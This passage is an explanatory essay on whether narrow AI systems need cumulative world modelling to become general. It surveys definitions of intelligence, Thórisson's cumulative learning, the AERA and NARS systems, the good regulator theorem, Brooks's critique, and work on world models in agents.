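# Whether narrow AI systems can become artificial general intelligence without building up a model of the world over time

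## The question and the terms it uses

A chess engine can beat every human player but cannot learn to cook. A person can learn both chess and cooking, as well as many things that nobody foresaw when that person was born. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call the engine narrow and the person general, and they disagree about what would make a narrow machine general.

One position in that disagreement is that general intelligence requires cumulative modelling, a process that keeps integrating new experience into one growing model of the world. On this view, narrow AI systems lack this process and cannot become general without it, however good they get at their own tasks.

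Much depends here on the words "general", "model" and "become", all of which carry more than one meaning in the literature.

### Yardsticks of generality

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a number. They picture an agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, exchanging signals with an environment. At each turn the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. The agent's intelligence is then

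Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in a given environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for most.

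Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores poorly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. They say that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. No program can compute K, so the score can only be approximated from a sample of environments. It works better as a definition than as a test, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it that way, defining progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

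In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) worries that performance is the wrong measure of intelligence. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can infer a general ability to acquire skills. We cannot infer this about a machine, because its developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, meaning how much competence at unfamiliar tasks a system gets out of a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Driving illustrates how much the experience behind a skill can differ. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, a journalist recalls needing 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving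 system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

Chollet also grades systems by how widely they generalise. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game does not generalise at all, because nothing it meets is new. An image classifier that sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would generalise broadly, across one family of tasks. Chollet defines full generality as the ability to handle entirely new tasks anywhere within the range of human experience, including tasks new to the system's developers. In 2019 he found it only in living things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises his own test, a set of abstract visual puzzles named ARC, as too narrow a proxy, and warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude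 for one class of puzzle.

The scheme most familiar in industry comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance ranges from "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through percentiles of skilled adults to "Superhuman". Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Deep Blue is classed as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and the modern chess engine Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI". A general system needs no physical abilities, but it must be able to learn, because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality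 by degrees, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that Morris and colleagues treat it as a binary property.

None of these measures makes the disputed claim true by definition. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings, Morris and colleagues insist on judging capabilities rather than processes, and Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns but prescribes no mechanism. All of them give weight to adapting to unfamiliar situations. A workable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can include this adaptability without specifying how a system achieves it. An AGI is a system that can acquire and use competence across about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, including tasks its builders did not foresee. A narrow AI system is competent only at the tasks, or in the domain, for which its builders made or trained it.

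### Why language models are hard to place

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, fits neither definition comfortably. The reason lies in how developers make one.

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training adjusts these weights. In training by prediction, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across much of the internet and many digitised books.

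In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a reward may follow, and the training program adjusts the weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. This produces a policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose an action given its situation and goal. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which the player guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right in half of all throws. If the coins might be biased, a better policy is to keep a count of past results and change the guess when the count looks lopsided. This policy is still a fixed rule, even though the record of results it uses grows with each throw.

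Developers first train a language model to predict text, then refine it with human feedback and reinforcement learning. When training ends, the weights are "frozen in time", as Transformer puts it. A frozen model is a trained network whose weights no longer change while people use it.

The context, which is the text or other input that the model can take into account at one time, can still change. In-context learning is improvement at a task from information in the context, with no change to the weights. For example, a model might play an invented card game better after a user pastes in the rules and a few sample hands. The improvement disappears when the context is cleared. To carry anything over, the system needs an external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases that it writes and later reads back into its context. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it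 input, manages its context and carries out its actions.

In theory, a frozen model can count as learning if it uses past interactions stored in its context or notes. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent is a function from its entire interaction history to its next action, and that function can stay the same forever. A frozen model that could consult its entire history would therefore qualify as an agent. Actual contexts are finite, however, and notes preserve only what the system wrote down.

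Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score language models on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10%, and 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full or nearly full marks in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but both models got zero in long-term memory storage, which includes the ability to keep learning and retain new information. Newer models have replaced these two, so the totals are mainly of historical interest, but the uneven profile explains why people disagree about whether such systems are generally intelligent. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, and regards huge contexts and external retrieval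 as ways to "fake persistence".

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take a milder position in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later framework from Google DeepMind. They note that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and hold that truly robust and adaptive behaviour calls for learning new knowledge and skills over time and retaining them. This is a claim about what an AGI should be able to do, and it leaves open whether the system's weights have to change.

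These definitions therefore classify the same model differently. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as general, at the "Emerging" level, as of September 2023. By Chollet's standard, its breadth is weak evidence of generality until someone shows that it doesn't come merely from the training data. The safest description of a frozen language model is that it has broad skills and that its generality is an open question.

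### Two senses of "world model"

*Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides research on world models into two strands. One treats a world model as an internal representation of how things are, and the other treats it as a predictor of how things will go. A cook uses the first kind of model to keep track of where the pans hang and which burner is lit, and the second to foresee that oil left on a high flame will catch fire.

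The predictive sense matters more for the dispute, because prediction is what makes planning possible. A policy takes in a situation and yields an action. A predictor takes in a situation *and* a possible action, and yields what would probably come next. An agent that has a predictor can try out several courses of action internally and carry out only the most promising, where an agent without one would have to learn by trial and error in the world itself. Accordingly, the term "world model" is best kept for information inside a system from which one can predict how the world will change, including in response to actions. (Whether a trained policy ends up containing such information even when nobody set out to put it there is a matter of controversy.)

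Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. Ding and colleagues place video generators such as OpenAI's Sora in the predictive strand, but acknowledge doubts about whether they are full world models. Pang and Sayama (2026), in *Business World Model*, say a world model should cover both the current state and its possible futures, and they exclude the same video generators because they do not explicitly support reasoning and planning.

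A chess engine has a world model in both senses. It stores the position of every piece, and its code can work out the position that any legal move would produce. Its world is a board of 64 squares. Programmers wrote the rules into it by hand, and nothing that happens in play adds to them. The case against narrow systems therefore has to be that their models cover too little and do not grow, rather than simply that they have no model.

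The idea of an internal predictor is older than AI as a field. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Kenneth Craik, a Scottish philosopher and psychologist, proposed that the brain uses small-scale models of external reality to predict events and try out possible actions without physically performing them. Pang and Sayama consider this a remarkably direct early statement of the idea. The phrase "world model" gained its present popularity after David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived it in 2018 for models that neural networks learn from data.

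### Three senses of "become general"

The remaining ambiguity is in the verb "become." In the plainest sense, a single system starts narrow and ends general, as a chess engine would if it taught itself other games, then learned to read, and eventually learned to plan a dinner.

Alternatively, engineers might *combine* several narrow systems, such as a chess engine, a vision system and a recipe planner, using software to pass work between them. The parts would not change, so only the assembly could become general, and the question would be whether it could handle tasks for which nobody had supplied a part. There is a respectable case for judging the assembly as a whole. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools and modules, and point out that the human brain has modules too. They admit the awkward result that a model then seems to gain intelligence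 when it is given a better harness, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent.

Finally, a narrow system might *build* a general one. A program that is good only at writing and testing software might design and train a far broader successor while remaining as narrow as before. Chollet makes a related point about chess programs, arguing that the intelligence on display belongs to the researchers who created the program, not to the program itself. We should likewise distinguish the builder from its product when the builder is a machine and the product is more capable.

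The claim that narrow AI must build up a model of the world over time to become general depends on what "become" means. If a narrow system grows into a general one, the claim is that the system itself must build the model. If several systems are combined, the claim applies to the whole, and no single part has to meet the requirement. If a narrow system builds a general successor, the claim applies to the successor, and the builder may not need such a model. A narrow system that built a general successor would therefore refute the view that narrow AI cannot lead to general intelligence, but not the view that the successor must keep modelling the world.

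## The argument that general intelligence needs cumulative modelling

"Building up a model of the world over time" needs a more exact definition before anyone can say whether general intelligence depends on it. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, and his collaborators give the most detailed account. *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018) describes a mechanism called cumulative modelling, and *Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019) defines the wider ability that the mechanism serves.

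### What the process involves

Cumulative modelling is a continuing process in which a system extracts regularities from experience and unifies them with what it already knows, correcting and extending one body of models. New information enters this process by default, whether or not it agrees with existing knowledge. Suppose a household robot slips on a wet floor one day and on ice the next. A cumulative modeller would look for what the two surfaces have in common instead of only storing two separate facts. It could then predict that spilled oil is slippery before stepping in it.

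Thórisson and colleagues argue that this unification must happen often, relative to the learner's lifetime. An ideal cumulative learner has no special training phase and never stops learning. It must also work out for itself which old knowledge applies to a new situation, because nothing in the physical world marks where one task ends and another begins. For example, they ask whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal, and whether doubles or badminton would be.

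Since memory is finite, the learner must also forget sensibly. Neural networks often do this badly. Training one on a new task can wipe out its skill at an old one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In Thórisson and Talbot's mechanism, knowledge consists of many small models, each linking a condition A to an outcome B. The system can use a model forwards to predict B when A appears. It can also work backwards to make a plan. If its goal is B, it can adopt A as a sub-goal, look for another model that leads to A, and continue until it reaches an action it can perform. If B has already happened, the system can work backwards to a possible explanation, that A occurred. The system records how often each model has been right and, when several apply, prefers those with better records.

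The system needs a seed from its designers to start. The seed contains at least one goal, one model connecting that goal to something the system can observe, one model of something it can change, and one action. The system then records which events follow which and creates new models from these pairs of events.

The system keeps its models in two sets. The working set guides prediction and action. The test set holds variants of the working models and does not affect what the system does. Whenever a working model applies, the system also computes what its variant would have predicted and compares both predictions with the outcome. It moves a variant that predicts better into the working set and deletes one that does not.

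The system creates variants of its models in three ways. After a wrong prediction, it limits the model to the cases it predicts correctly and creates another for the exceptions. After a correct prediction, it widens the model by dropping a condition, then checks whether the prediction still comes true. When it uses several models in series, it can compress them into one that predicts the last outcome directly from the first condition.

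### A ball meets a wall

Thórisson and Talbot mention the ball in the video game Pong, whose next position a model can compute from the previous two until the ball hits something. It is easy to extend the example to the moment when it does. Suppose the screen has columns numbered 0 to 10, with walls at both ends, and the ball moves two columns at each step. The working set contains one straight-line model:

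next column = 2 × current column − previous column

After seeing the ball at column 4 and then at column 6, the system correctly predicts column 8. After seeing it at columns 8 and 10, the system predicts column 12, but the ball reappears at column 8.

The system now narrows its model by adding an exception based on what it has just seen, for example that a ball moving right at column 10 and height 3 will turn back. The exception starts out this specific because the system cannot tell from a single bounce which features mattered. The system then tests the exception on later bounces. Thórisson and Talbot require that, in the cases it takes over, the exception is right wherever the old model was right and at least once where the old model was wrong. The straight-line model still applies everywhere else, so the two together are strictly better than the original.

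When the exception model has made a correct prediction, the system tries to widen it by dropping a condition. If it drops the height condition, the new model predicts that any ball moving right at column 10 turns back. This holds at every height, so the new model replaces the specific one. If it drops the column condition instead, the new model predicts that any ball moving right turns back, wherever it is. This fails in open space, where the straight-line model already predicts correctly. The system deletes this wider model because a wider model must not introduce errors in cases that other models handle.

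Bounces at column 0 produce a second exception. The system may eventually replace the two column numbers with a variable and form a more general model, that a ball turns back when it reaches a wall. It can do this only if it can observe walls. Otherwise, it could learn that the ball turns back at columns 0 and 10 but not why. Thórisson and Talbot argue more generally that when most of the relevant variables are hidden, even a fully deterministic world looks partly random to the learner, and some of the learner's models will always be wrong some of the time.

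Compression comes last and is the least important. A ball seen at column 6 and then column 8 will reach the wall in one step and be back at column 8 in two. The system can work this out by using the straight-line model and then the bounce model, or it can store the combined result as one model. Storing the combined model saves computation but doesn't cover any new situations.

Using the same models for prediction and for action also helps the system learn what causes what. Suppose that each impact produces a beep and a flash at the same moment. The beep predicts the flash, the flash predicts the beep, and the impact predicts both, so all these models forecast equally well. But a system that tries to prevent the flash by muting the beep will find that the flash still occurs. It will then delete the models that link beep and flash and keep those that start from the impact. A system that only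 observed would have no reason to delete any of these models.

Thórisson and Talbot argue that many small improvements of this kind make the models as a whole more reliable over time. But "strictly better" can only mean better on the cases that the system has tested, and a variant that has passed every test so far may fail later, for instance if someone coats the wall with glue. Thórisson and Talbot also leave open how general the method is and how well it scales.

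### AERA and NARS

Two research systems put much of this into practice. One is AERA (the Auto-Catalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), developed by Thórisson's group and its partners, which builds small two-way models of the kind just described. It can learn from any digital data, starting with simple correlations, as long as its seed contains a drive that refers to something it can observe. It saves memory by replacing specific values with variables and ranges. Its models are not tied to particular tasks, so it can use a model learned in one task in any other where the model's conditions hold.

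According to Thórisson and Talbot, their methods have produced a system that learned by observation to perform complex tasks and to use grammatical language about its immediate situation. In *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, Thórisson (2021) describes tests of interaction between people and robots, and calls the approach the only known one to have demonstrated autonomous general learning of this sort. This is the developers' own assessment, and most of the work listed on OpenAERA's *Publications* page comes from Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, where Thórisson works.

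NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), developed by Pei Wang at Temple University, is based on logic. Wang designed it on the assumption that a system will never have enough knowledge, time or memory for the problems it faces. NARS accepts information on any subject at any time, as long as its formal language can express it. It weighs all the evidence it has accumulated on a question, and it reorganises its knowledge even when no particular problem requires it. When resources run short, it lowers the priority of some items and removes others.

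Thórisson, Wang and colleagues present both systems as steps towards cumulative learning and say that much remains to be done before one machine can match learning in nature. Neither system has shown nearly the breadth of a current language model. The two systems make the idea of cumulative modelling concrete, but they are not yet evidence that it leads to general intelligence.

### Four test cases

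Thórisson and colleagues give criteria for cumulative learning but don't work through everyday examples. The criteria are easy to apply to older kinds of AI but much harder to apply to language models.

An *expert system*, such as the medical diagnosis programs of the 1970s, applies rules that specialists dictated to programmers. The program does not learn from its own experience, so it fails the definition even if its rules form one consistent body and describe causes and effects. If a rule leads to a wrong diagnosis, the program will repeat the mistake until a person edits the rule.

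A chess engine may examine millions of positions during a game and store some of the results for reuse, but these results apply to particular positions and do not change how it plays later games. Engines that learned by playing against themselves come closer to cumulative modelling, because during training they extracted regularities from their own games and corrected earlier mistakes. In a typical engine of this kind, however, the learning ended before release and covered only one board game.

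A frozen language model within one session is a borderline case. If it loses several hands of an invented card game, infers that red cards beat black ones, and starts to win, it has used its existing knowledge of card games to learn a regularity from experience. But nothing in the context corrects the knowledge in its weights. Whether this counts as cumulative modelling depends on what we take the learner's lifetime to be. The process looks like a small version of it within the session, but nothing accumulates over the months in which people use the model.

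*The same model with notes it keeps* can carry the lesson about red cards into next week's game. To satisfy the definition, the system would also have to unify its notes rather than just store them as a diary does. It would have to revise old notes when new ones contradict them, merge related notes into general rules, and find the right note when it matters.

A system that did all this could fairly be called a cumulative modeller, because Thórisson and colleagues focus on externally measurable characteristics and leave the learning method open. It would even hold knowledge in separate pieces that it could inspect and change one at a time, which Thórisson finds missing in neural networks. But its weights would not change. If they encoded a false belief, a note correcting it would have to override that belief every time the system read the note.

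### The argument in five premises

Thórisson's papers supply most of the case for thinking that general intelligence needs this process, although none of them sets it out in exactly these steps:

1. A general agent meets tasks that nobody specified in advance.
2. To deal with them, it needs a model of how the world responds to action.
3. No such model can be complete beforehand, so the model must keep growing.
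4. The material for this growth is sensory experience.
5. Narrow systems lack this process, and neither enlarging them nor joining them together supplies it.

If all five premises are true, a narrow system cannot become general until it, or the larger system it belongs to, acquires cumulative modelling. This does not rule out engineers adding cumulative modelling to a system that began without it.

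Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since the definition of AGI already includes tasks that its builders did not foresee, but it is easy to read too much into it. The numbered argument in Thórisson's 2021 paper concerns what he calls autonomous general learning, in which a machine learns about unfamiliar things without a teacher. Such a machine must keep learning by definition. But an AGI might conceivably handle many unfamiliar tasks by applying what it already knows, and the premises about models have to rule this out.

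In support of premise 2, Thórisson and Talbot cite a theorem from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Researchers disagree about whether this theorem, or more recent ones about trained agents, proves that general competence requires a model.

The case for premise 3 rests on the size and variety of the world. Thórisson and colleagues point out that a learner cannot be in several places at once, and it cannot know in advance everything that will matter. Thórisson adds that the possible arrangements of things far outnumber what any learner could list. Because a learner sees so little of the world, it will form conflicting hypotheses about anything new, and reducing those conflicts is a continuing task.

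Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, reach a similar conclusion from the practical difficulties of using AI outside the laboratory. Real-world data are heavy-tailed, meaning that developers will always miss some rare cases, however many they collect. The data are also non-stationary, meaning that their patterns change over time. A larger training set solves neither problem. Developers can adapt a model to a particular use with further training on suitable data, but Dupoux and colleagues object that this still takes a great deal of human work and may fail, because the model was not designed to adapt.

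These are good reasons to think that no model will ever be complete, but they don't show that a model must keep growing. A street map leaves out parked cars, and drivers can still use it because they see the cars when they get there. To show that a model must keep growing, a proponent has to show that some gaps will matter to the agent's tasks, and that the agent can't fill them by observing what is in front of it and then discarding the information.

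Premise 4 can be read broadly or narrowly, depending on what counts as experience. Thórisson includes any measurement that reaches the system through its sensors and whatever the system can observe of its own internal operations. AERA accepts any digital data, and Thórisson and colleagues also allow explicit teaching. Text can count as experience on this broad reading, so the premise excludes very little. Other proponents use the term more narrowly to mean contact with the physical world through sight, touch or movement.

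Premise 5 makes separate claims about enlarging systems and about joining them. Thórisson wrote in 2021 that no artificial neural network yet learned cumulatively, because developers train each network in one continuous session and then switch off its learning. If that is the obstacle, a larger network trained the same way faces it too. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years and reached the rank of Grandmaster. Its win rate later levelled off. Each region has only about 200 human Grandmasters, and some leading players suspect that the same opponents met AlphaStar often enough to learn its weaknesses, while it could not learn theirs. The post presents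 this explanation as anecdotal. The example does not show that a larger program would also have levelled off, but it illustrates how a fixed skill can become less effective when opponents keep adapting.

There is less evidence for the claim about joining systems. Thórisson and colleagues say that engineers cannot feasibly combine different mechanisms with incompatible theoretical foundations into one coherent system. They treat this as something any student of systems engineering knows, and cite no failed attempts. Their remark is also about combining learning mechanisms inside one learner, so it does not rule out linking finished specialist systems, such as a chess engine and a recipe planner.

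Even if every premise of the argument is true, cumulative modelling might not be enough for general intelligence. In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) argue that general intelligence requires causal knowledge, reasoning and cognitive development within a single architecture. They describe these components as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and call their principles "defeasible" axioms, meaning that new evidence could overturn them.

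### Who holds which premises

Thórisson comes closest to holding all five premises, if sensory experience is understood broadly. Other researchers in this debate accept parts of the argument, often for different reasons. Transformer distinguishes between critics who think the structure of large language models prevents them from representing the world as people do and those who blame the way developers train the models. Thórisson mainly objects to their structure. He wants explicit models with identifiable parts, and doubts that neural networks can provide them without significant changes.

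Brenden Lake and three co-authors defended a strong form of premise 2 in their 2017 paper *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argued that such machines should build causal models that support explanation, not merely recognise patterns. According to Bakshi's summary in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), they think a human-like learner must start with intuitive physics, intuitive psychology, and the ability to compose new ideas out of familiar ones. This qualifies premise 4, because some of the framework is in place before most of the experience. Lake and his co-authors were describing *human-like* learning, which need not be the only route to general competence.

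Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta studies the neocortex, comes closer to the full argument. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he proposes that the brain learns thousands of models of the world through movement, and that intelligent machines will also have to learn continuously and through movement. He therefore holds premises 2 and 3 and the demanding version of premise 4. He has less reason to object to joining systems together, as long as each part keeps learning, because in his theory the brain is itself a large collection of models that reach agreement by a kind of vote.

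Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, seems at first to support the whole argument. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his view that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and describes his new company, AMI, as an attempt to build world models instead. With Dupoux and Malik, LeCun also argues strongly for premise 3. They write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, and that human experts do the learning for them. Their proposed design, so far only a blueprint, has one component that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides when each should operate.

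Yet LeCun rejects other parts of the argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, dismisses generality as a goal. It argues that people are specialists who adapt quickly within the range of tasks evolution prepared them for, and that they seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. It argues that AI should likewise aim to adapt quickly to useful tasks, because a system that spreads limited resources over every task will do worse at each one.

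Goldfeder and colleagues think that world models help with adaptation, but they do not require any one architecture. For a job that needs several kinds of expertise, they would build the best specialists available and engineer the coordination between them. LeCun therefore accepts what premise 1 says about unforeseen tasks but not its use of the word "general", and he does not accept premise 5 as it stands.

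Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gives most weight to premise 3. His "big world hypothesis" holds that the world will always be much larger than any agent's capacity to represent it. Dupoux and colleagues also cite Sutton and David Silver as arguing that language models cannot get beyond existing human knowledge because they do not interact with an environment. This argument is a version of premise 4 that emphasizes an agent's own interaction, whether or not the agent has a body.

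Sutton and Thórisson differ on design. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. Someone who accepts that lesson will hesitate to specify by hand what form an agent's models should take, and may expect a great deal from enlarging a system, provided it learns from its own experience.

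These researchers share doubts about language models, and they broadly agree that an intelligent system should keep learning while people use it. But they disagree about whether its knowledge needs explicit parts, how much of that knowledge should be there at the start, and whether specialist systems can work together well enough to achieve general intelligence.

### Two weaknesses of form

Some objections to the argument do not depend on evidence about any particular system. One is that the word "model" can change meaning between premises 2 and 3.

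Thórisson uses the word "model" in two senses. Citing Conant and Ashby, he says that any representation of a thing is by definition a model of it. He also defines a model more narrowly, as a composite structure, containing a phenomenon's parts and their relations, that a system can use to predict, explain and re-create the phenomenon. A thermostat can use a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The strip's curvature represents the temperature, so it is a model in the broad sense, but it has no parts to which the thermostat could add a fact about open windows. Premise 2 is easy to accept in the broad sense, but premise 3 requires a model that can grow, which tends to bring in the composite sense. Showing that a general agent needs a model in the broad sense does not show that it needs one with parts it can extend and correct.

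Thórisson gives two reasons for the composite sense. A flat list of if-then rules could not cope with a world in which familiar parts keep turning up in new combinations. A learner must also be able to reach a mistaken piece of knowledge to correct it without disturbing everything else. These are sensible points about what the knowledge must make possible, but a neural network might achieve it with information spread across millions of weights. Thórisson himself says he is concerned with functions, not with how a system implements them.

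The argument is stronger if "model" consistently means predictive information about the world. Premise 2 then means more than that the system contains some representation, and it needs separate support. Premise 3 means that this information must keep increasing while the system is in use, whether in explicit structures, notes or weights.

The other weakness is that training a language model looks a good deal like cumulative modelling. Training extracts regularities from text into a single set of weights, and later examples correct the effects of earlier ones. If this counts as cumulative modelling, no AGI produced by training could disprove the claim that AGI requires it, even one whose weights never changed again and which kept no notes. The claim would then give no reason to doubt that today's methods could produce such a system.

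The definition in *Cumulative Learning* avoids this problem by requiring the system to learn throughout its operational life, with no separate learning phase. A frozen model that mastered a wide range of unforeseen tasks, and retained nothing between them, would then be a counterexample to the claim. But this works only if proponents say in advance what counts as the learner. Suppose a company replaces its model every few months with a new one, trained partly on records of how people used the old one. Each model stops learning on the day of its release, but the company as a whole, including its engineers, records and succession of models, never stops. If the company counts as the learner, the claim is again very hard to refute.

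To be testable, the claim therefore has to be that the system itself does the modelling, does it during use, and carries the results over to later tasks. Suppose a model with frozen weights became general while revising and unifying its own notes. Anyone who requires only a growing body of knowledge could count this as support for the claim, but anyone who requires the weights to change would have to count it as a refutation. Proponents need to specify which they require before the result is known.

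## Whether general competence requires a model of the world

Premise 2 is that an agent can handle tasks nobody specified in advance only if it has a model of how the world responds to its actions. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best-known attempt to prove something like this in 1970, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a famous attack on the idea in 1991. Brooks meant something different by "model" than Conant and Ashby did. The sense that matters most for premise 2 is predictive information about the world, including the effects of the agent's own actions.

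### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that holds an outcome steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its nervous system senses the cold at the skin and responds before the blood cools. The cow seems to anticipate the effects of the cold, and it is natural to suppose that anything able to do this must have a model of its surroundings.

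Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns three sets of events: what happens in the system (S), how the regulator responds (R), and the outcomes that the two produce together (Z). The less the outcome varies, the better the regulation. They measure this variation by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become closer to equally likely.

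For the proof, suppose that a regulator has achieved the lowest possible entropy but sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by using one response slightly more often and the other slightly less, so that the two outcomes became more unequal in frequency. This contradicts the assumption, so all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore use just one of them every time without raising the entropy, and the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping".

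*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the example of a thermostat, which can seem to have a real model of the weather. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and the thermostat can heat, do nothing or cool. If only the matching response keeps the room at 20 degrees, the best thermostat heats in cold weather and cools in hot weather, and someone watching it could infer the weather from what it does. But suppose the room also has a shutter that keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather. A regulator that closes the shutter and leaves it closed is also optimal, and very simple. It still qualifies as a "model" of the weather because it has one fixed response to each event, even though the response is always the same and the regulator contains no information about the weather.

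*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and concludes that the theorem is not meaningful evidence that an agent has a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth argues that Conant and Ashby's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. In his reading, they prove that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves *as if* it first worked out the state of the system and then chose its response, whether or not it actually does so. Wentworth offers a modified theorem with conditions under which the regulator must work out the state. A commenter on his original post cites similar doubts by the mathematician John Baez.

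Conant and Ashby's theorem is weak evidence for premise 2. They were more careful in the body of the paper than in its title, pointing out that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, though these are all more complicated than they need to be. Yet they also wrote that the theorem makes model-making compulsory, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The proof does not support claims this strong. Its fixed mapping runs from events to responses, which makes it a policy rather than a predictor, and it may hold no information about what would have happened had the regulator acted differently. The theorem also concerns a single regulating task, whereas premise 2 is about agents that face many different tasks.

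### Brooks's case against internal models

In "Intelligence without representation", Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. An agent with working sensors can look at the world when it needs to know something, so it has little use for an internal copy that may be wrong or out of date. Brooks complained that AI researchers had designed neat formal models of the world, assumed that the senses would somehow fill them in, and then worked on planning and learning inside these models without finding out what a creature needs from its senses to act. He wanted to connect perception directly to action and let intelligent behaviour emerge from the interaction.

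A cleaning robot that turns whenever its bumper touches something shows the appeal of working without a model of the world. It can cover most of a floor without a floor plan, and nobody has to update the robot when the furniture moves.

Brooks argued against a narrower kind of representation than the title of his paper "Intelligence without Representation" suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later work in which he notes that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. In that work, he says traditional AI expected an objective model containing separate entities that the system identifies and tracks over time, with a one-to-one correspondence between the model and the world. A robot could have none of this and still hold predictive information, spread among the rules that link what it senses to what it does.

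Richens and colleagues think that later developments have largely supported Brooks's view. Model-free agents learn to act well without being given a predictor of their environment or explicitly trained to build one, and some generalise across many tasks. But there is growing evidence that such agents may learn *implicit* models. An agent without an explicit model may therefore still need the information that such a model would hold.

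### How to read a model off an agent's choices

Richens and his three co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, try to settle this with a proof. They imagine a world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees exactly which state the world is in and chooses among at least two actions. A transition probability is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. These probabilities never change, so the world is "stationary". The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake traps it permanently. A world model here is an estimate of the transition probabilities with a limit on its error.

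The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Larger goals combine these in a fixed order or as alternatives. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To do well, the robot has to choose the option that is more likely to work.

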